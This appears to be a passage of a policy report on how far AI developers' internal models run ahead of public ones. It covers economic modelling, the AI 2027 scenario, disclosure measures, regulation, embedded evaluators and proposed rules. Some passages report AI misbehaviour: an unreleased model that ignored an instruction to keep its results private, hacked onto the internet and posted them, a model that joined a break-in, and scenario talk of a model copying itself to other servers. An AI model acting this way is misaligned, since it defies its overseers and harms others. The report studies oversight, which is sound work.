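4. Households and foreign customers provide 30 percent of revenue, and their spending counts fully toward GDP. Businesses provide the rest. For each dollar they spend on AI, they sell $1.50 more of their own products a year later.
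5. US output is $30 trillion a year. Customers don't cut other spending to pay for AI, prices don't change, and the example leaves out data-center construction.

The first developer withdraws its products at the start and earns $3 billion a year from a few partners who use the old model. The second releases each model when the next one is ready. The third releases each model as soon as it is finished. The table compares them after two years.

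| | Almost nothing sold | Sales one model behind | Everything sold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model inside the company | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Best model on general sale | None | 150 | 160 |
| Annual revenue | $3 billion | $183 billion | $229 billion |
| Contribution to annual GDP | $64 billion | $213 billion | $252 billion |
| Share of US output | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

For the developer that sells one model behind, the $213 billion consists of $60 billion of research, $55 billion of sales to households and foreign customers, and $98 billion of extra sales by its business customers. Those businesses spent about $66 billion on the developer's AI a year earlier.

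Delaying every model by four months lowers GDP by only about 0.1 percent. Selling almost nothing makes a larger difference, but still only about 0.6 percent of output. It would also require someone to provide $60 billion a year without expecting sales. At that rate, Anthropic's September cash would have lasted a little over two years.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows each developer's contribution as a share of US output.

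| Change | Almost nothing sold | Sales one model behind | Everything sold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Business customers sell nothing extra | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Business customers sell $5 more per dollar spent | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Each new model improves by 20 points instead of 10 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| The research budget doubles | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

When a developer sells its models, its contribution to measured output depends heavily on how much its business customers gain from each dollar they spend on them. If customers gain nothing, the developer can sell its best model to everyone and still contribute only 0.4 percent. If it sells almost nothing, its contribution depends almost entirely on its research budget, however good its models are.

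These results also depend on the assumption that faster progress raises revenue. With 20-point improvements, the developer that sells everything at once would earn $873 billion a year by the end, which is hard to believe unless its models could take over a large share of office work. If revenue grew by 25 percent per model however much each one improved, doubling the rate of progress wouldn't change GDP in any of the three cases.

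The $1.50 is a guess. If the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues are right and the same gain applies to the whole US economy, AI will add 0.8 percent to output in three years, or about $240 billion a year. That would be the effect of all developers together, and the example attributes as much to one, which may be too high. But the executives answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out, and they might expect more now.

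### The *AI 2027* scenario

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that keeps selling AI while withholding its best models. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it would without AI. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 only after competitors have matched its previous public model, and late that year it adds Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper. In 2026 it earns $35 billion in revenue and spends $40 billion on compute.

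In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. It cites the danger that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to other servers and survive there, but it also wants to concentrate on research. Agent-2 generates training data for Agent-3, which OpenBrain starts using in March and also keeps internal. In July, competitors release models nearly as capable as what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by selling Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and a tenth of the price. The public first hears of the next model, Agent-4, through a leak in October.

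In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms improve three times as fast as they would without AI in January, four times as fast in March and ten times as fast in June. If each rate lasts until the next, OpenBrain makes 28 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in six months. About half of overall progress in the scenario comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, so the total is about 17 months' worth. If ordinary progress is 15 points a year, customers would fall about 21 points further behind by the end of June, compared with 7.5 points without the acceleration.

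*AI 2027* treats sales most like the middle case in the example above. OpenBrain's revenue reaches an annual rate of $191 billion by October 2027, although customers never get its best model. The revenue forecast for 2026 was, if anything, too low, although critics have compared the story to a pitch to investors in which enormous profits arrive just before the money runs out. Anthropic alone took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent less than half as much on compute as OpenBrain's $40 billion.

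The forecasts for 2027 are much less certain. AI 2027 extrapolates existing trends up to 2026, but its later forecasts depend on how much AI accelerates research. It says the 2027 events could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. In July 2025, its median date for a superhuman coder, the step that Agent-3 represents, also moved back by a year and a half.

A co-author goes further in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, writing that companies probably won't release many new models during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself extremely quickly. They would rather use the resources to speed up the explosion. The result could be a data center full of superintelligent AI in a world that has otherwise hardly changed, perhaps without very good AI products for consumers.

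### Would progress look sudden from outside?

Progress that is steady inside a company can reach everyone else in jumps. Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months, and its rate of improvement rises from 15 points a year to 60. The gain from each release then grows from 5 points to 20. Even at the faster rate, staff who get an improved version every week see gains of only about 1 point at a time.

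This is the reason to think an intelligence explosion could happen in secret. If companies keep releasing models at about the same intervals while capabilities accelerate, customers will see larger jumps even if progress inside the companies is continuous. Companies might also release models less often, because they would care less about attracting users when their best models were more useful as researchers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, calls increasingly automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise". The experts disagreed about how likely that was.

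A skeptic can reply that acceleration could be gradual. If each release's gain were 10 percent larger than the previous one, the gains would grow from 5 points to 5.5 and then 6. They would take about five years to reach 20, and customers would have time to adjust. The outcome depends on how quickly research speeds up. METR found that the pace at Anthropic roughly doubled within a year or so, but that doesn't show whether it will double again.

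A better model may also be only slightly more useful to customers whose current one is good enough for their work. On long tasks, however, a modest improvement can turn an unreliable assistant into one that a company trusts to work alone. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a ten-step task without an error on about 35 percent of its attempts. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will succeed on about 90 percent of them.

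Competition would make the jumps smaller. If three equally advanced developers each released a model every four months, with their releases evenly staggered, the best model on sale would improve about every six weeks, by about 7 points instead of 20. Cheap models would also do much of the work that customers now buy from expensive ones, which would reduce the reward for a sudden lead. But competition helps only while the developers stay roughly level and keep releasing models. If all three held back their best models, competition wouldn't make the progress the public sees any smoother.

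Even a 20-point jump in the capability of the best model on sale would be hard to detect in GDP. If that model eventually raised US output by 1 percent, and companies adopted it evenly over three years, it would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. BEA revised its estimate of growth for the third quarter of 2026 by three times as much in a single month.

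## How could outsiders tell that it was happening?

National accounts are too coarse to reveal a gap between internal and public models, and capital spending figures don't show how much goes to research and how much to serving customers. A satellite account for AI would help only if developers reported how they divide their compute. Better evidence has to come from inside the companies, and so far they have usually published it months late.

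### Figures that developers could publish

If a developer reported how much compute it used for research and how much for customers, outsiders could see a shift toward research even while revenue stayed flat. Outsiders could roughly estimate this split from Anthropic's prospectus, but it came out in October 2026 and covered the first half of the year, so the figures for January were nine months old. Anthropic's quarterly reports as a listed company will be more current.

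The split would still not show whether a developer keeps its best model for internal use. Suppose two developers each spend $6 billion on research compute. One spends $5 billion of that on models it will sell, while the other spends $5 billion on a model only its staff will use. Their accounts would look the same. Reporting spending on the two kinds of model separately would solve this in principle, but during training a developer may not know whether it will sell the model.

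Another possible sign is the age of the models that a developer earns its revenue from. If 80 percent of the revenue came from models more than a year old, the developer might be withholding newer ones, or its customers might be content with old, cheap models. This measure would miss a developer that withholds a teacher model and sells only a new student model, because all its revenue would come from new models, however far ahead the teacher was.

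Outsiders would learn more from knowing when staff first used each model, but they often find out how long a release was delayed only afterwards. In October 2026, months after the delay had ended, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

Test scores for internal models would measure the gap directly. METR's chart of Anthropic's scores appeared in November and ran to late September, so it was about two months behind. *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) says the chart dates each internal model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. If a small research team had a model three weeks before everyone else, the chart would miss about 1.5 points of progress at METR's recent rate.

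Figures on research agents are less direct. In September OpenAI published a chart of its daily AI spending per researcher, which rose from about $150 in early July to roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the steep climb in late July came when staff got access to the model later sold as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it five or six weeks before its release. But OpenAI published the chart after Astra was already on sale, and the climb could have other causes. For example, spending measured at customer prices doubles if researchers switch to a model that costs twice as much, even if they use it no more.

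### Accidents and leaks

Outsiders learned about some unreleased models because something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private. The publication Transformer reports that the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The same week, OpenAI said that another unreleased model had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

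An accident like this proves that a model exists and gives some idea of what it can do. It doesn't show how widely staff use the model or how far ahead it is of the models on sale. A developer with better security would have fewer accidents, so a lack of them is not evidence that it has no unreleased models.

Employees know more than outsiders, who can rarely check what they say. After Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared the companies' unreleased models, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. The law partly determines whether they can speak safely.

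### What the law requires

Developers' safety policies have long focused on testing models before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger the buyer. But an AI model can cause harm while only its developer's staff are using it. Toh (2026) likewise argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view.

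#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives a new model to its staff in Paris might therefore already fall under the Act. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments for and against this reading, which Pistillo still called an open question in May 2026.

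The rules are especially unclear when an American company uses a model only in California. Another clause covers systems whose output is used in the European Union, and it might apply if the model wrote code for a product sold in Europe.

The Act also treats a general-purpose model separately from a system built around it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the model comes under the rules once the developer integrates it into a system. But a recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the Act excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exclusion may or may not cover a model that writes training data for next year's product.

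Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A developer could argue that building better AI is scientific research. But a frontier model rarely has a single purpose, and if staff also use it to draft contracts or repair the company's products, the exemption shouldn't apply on a literal reading. Kwon and Casper consider the exemption narrow.

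Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. If internal use counts as putting a system into service, this exemption ends when staff start using it for real work. Otherwise, a developer could use the system in-house for years and describe all of that use as development.

Outsiders would learn little about internal models even if the EU AI Act applied to them. Under the Act's code of practice, a developer writes a detailed report on a model when placing it on the market. For internal models, the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures. The developer must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

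#### California and New York

Laws in two American states explicitly mention internal use. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but differs in some details, as Kwon and Casper show.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
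| Reports on the risks of internal use | Quarterly summary | Quarterly summary |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Register of developers | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for some employees | No |
| Independent check of the reports | No | No |

Some duties in both laws depend on whether a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A company could give a model to 200 researchers for a month and claim that this was not extensive use. Neither law specifies which changes to a model require a new report between quarters, even though a developer can retrain an internal model every week.

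The quarterly summaries are confidential and cover catastrophic risk, so the public wouldn't see the gap between internal and public models in them. A developer can comply without publishing its best model's scores, the date staff got access to it, or the compute they use to run it.

Another weakness of SB 53 is that its main duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An independent developer that was funded by investors and sold almost nothing would be exempt from those duties, however capable its models were. Google would be covered even if it withheld every Gemini model, because of its revenue from other products.

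The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let federal regulators demand code, training data and the model itself, but they could enforce it only once a developer released a system outside the company. Kwon and Casper call the underlying problem circular, because regulators need to know about an internal model before they can ask about it. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site who see monitoring data as it comes in.

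### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders more access than any of these laws requires. On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control."

As of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over the publication of evaluators' reports, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch them at work and barring them from working at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its negotiations, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text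 of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public. Redactions can remove a lot, as METR's report on Anthropic's research pace showed.

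Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Faculty, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, belongs to the consulting company Accenture, which already ran a business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

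OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The table is based on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would catch them | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
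| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, may speak only to certain people and will stay for a few months at most. None will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The restriction on Transluce is the most damaging one for measuring the internal–public gap, although one of Apollo's two reports will cover OpenAI's internal use of its models.

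Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the firings give their former colleagues reason to be careful about talking to evaluators.

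In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." That is probably true of safety practices as a whole. Measuring the gap is a much smaller job, which one evaluator could do by keeping a list of internal models, their scores, and the dates staff got access to each model. The developer would still have to allow publication.

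### Proposals and their costs

Apollo Research wants developers to treat the start of internal use as seriously as a public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, it recommends testing each advanced model for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend, before staff use it. Developers would also set rules on who may use the model and for what. A technical team would monitor its use, and a board would oversee the decisions. Before internal use begins, developers would share a report on the model with cleared employees and government agencies. They would also plan for emergencies with governments. Apollo drew on rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides.

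This would slow research somewhat. If testing took two weeks and a developer finished three major models a year, its staff would wait six weeks a year. The developer would also need to decide which of its weekly updates required new tests. Governments would know much more under this plan, but the public would not.

One argument for that secrecy is the risk of theft. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes unreleased models as a prime target, including for foreign governments. A public report on a model's abilities would help thieves decide what to steal and show competitors what was possible. A single index score published a few months later would reveal far less.

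Jacob Brinton proposes a simpler rule under which developers could use only publicly released models for their own research. The public could then see the models used to build the next generation. He thinks the rule would ease the race between developers without badly hurting their revenue, and that the United States could keep its lead over China. But he doesn't expect the rule alone to slow AI development enough.

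How much a developer would lose depends on how much the newest model helps its research. By the earlier rough estimates, four months of exclusive use gives the developer a lead of between nine days and seven weeks. It would either lose that lead or release the model sooner.

The most serious objection to Brinton's rule is that it would press developers to release models sooner. Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help criminals break into hospital computers. Today it can use the model for research while it spends two months building safeguards. Under the rule, it would have to use the old model for research during those two months, and a less careful competitor would move ahead. Safety researchers also need to study a model before its release, so the rule would need an exception that developers would be tempted to stretch.

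A developer could also follow the rule in name only by charging $10,000 per million tokens, or by selling a version that refuses many requests while its staff use one that doesn't. *Model access for third parties*, an online essay, lists such safeguards, delayed release and no release at all as reasons outsiders can fall behind. Every release also gives competitors a chance to train on the model's answers.

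*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* suggests sharing internal models only with researchers at other AI companies. Criminals would get no access, and a developer would gain less of an advantage from automating its research. But the essay acknowledges that sharing would probably speed up AI progress at first by helping companies that had fallen behind, and that the US government lacks the expertise to enforce the sharing.

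The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison, suggested instead that only the company with the best model should be barred from using it for frontier research, and that everyone else should have access to it. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, but he offered this rule as a test for companies that call for one. He claims that the frontier would by definition stop advancing under this rule, but a competitor could use the best model to build a better one.

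In an essay on November 30, Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. He also asked Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If a developer releases its models after about 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves it about 106 days of exclusive use, while a 60- to 90-day wait would leave it about 30 to 60. Unlike Brinton's rule, a waiting period gives a developer no extra reason to release a model early.

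Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post about the essay, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company waits. An embedded evaluator with access to usage records could probably verify the dates. Policing the exemption for safety and security research would be harder, because Anthropic decides which work qualifies.
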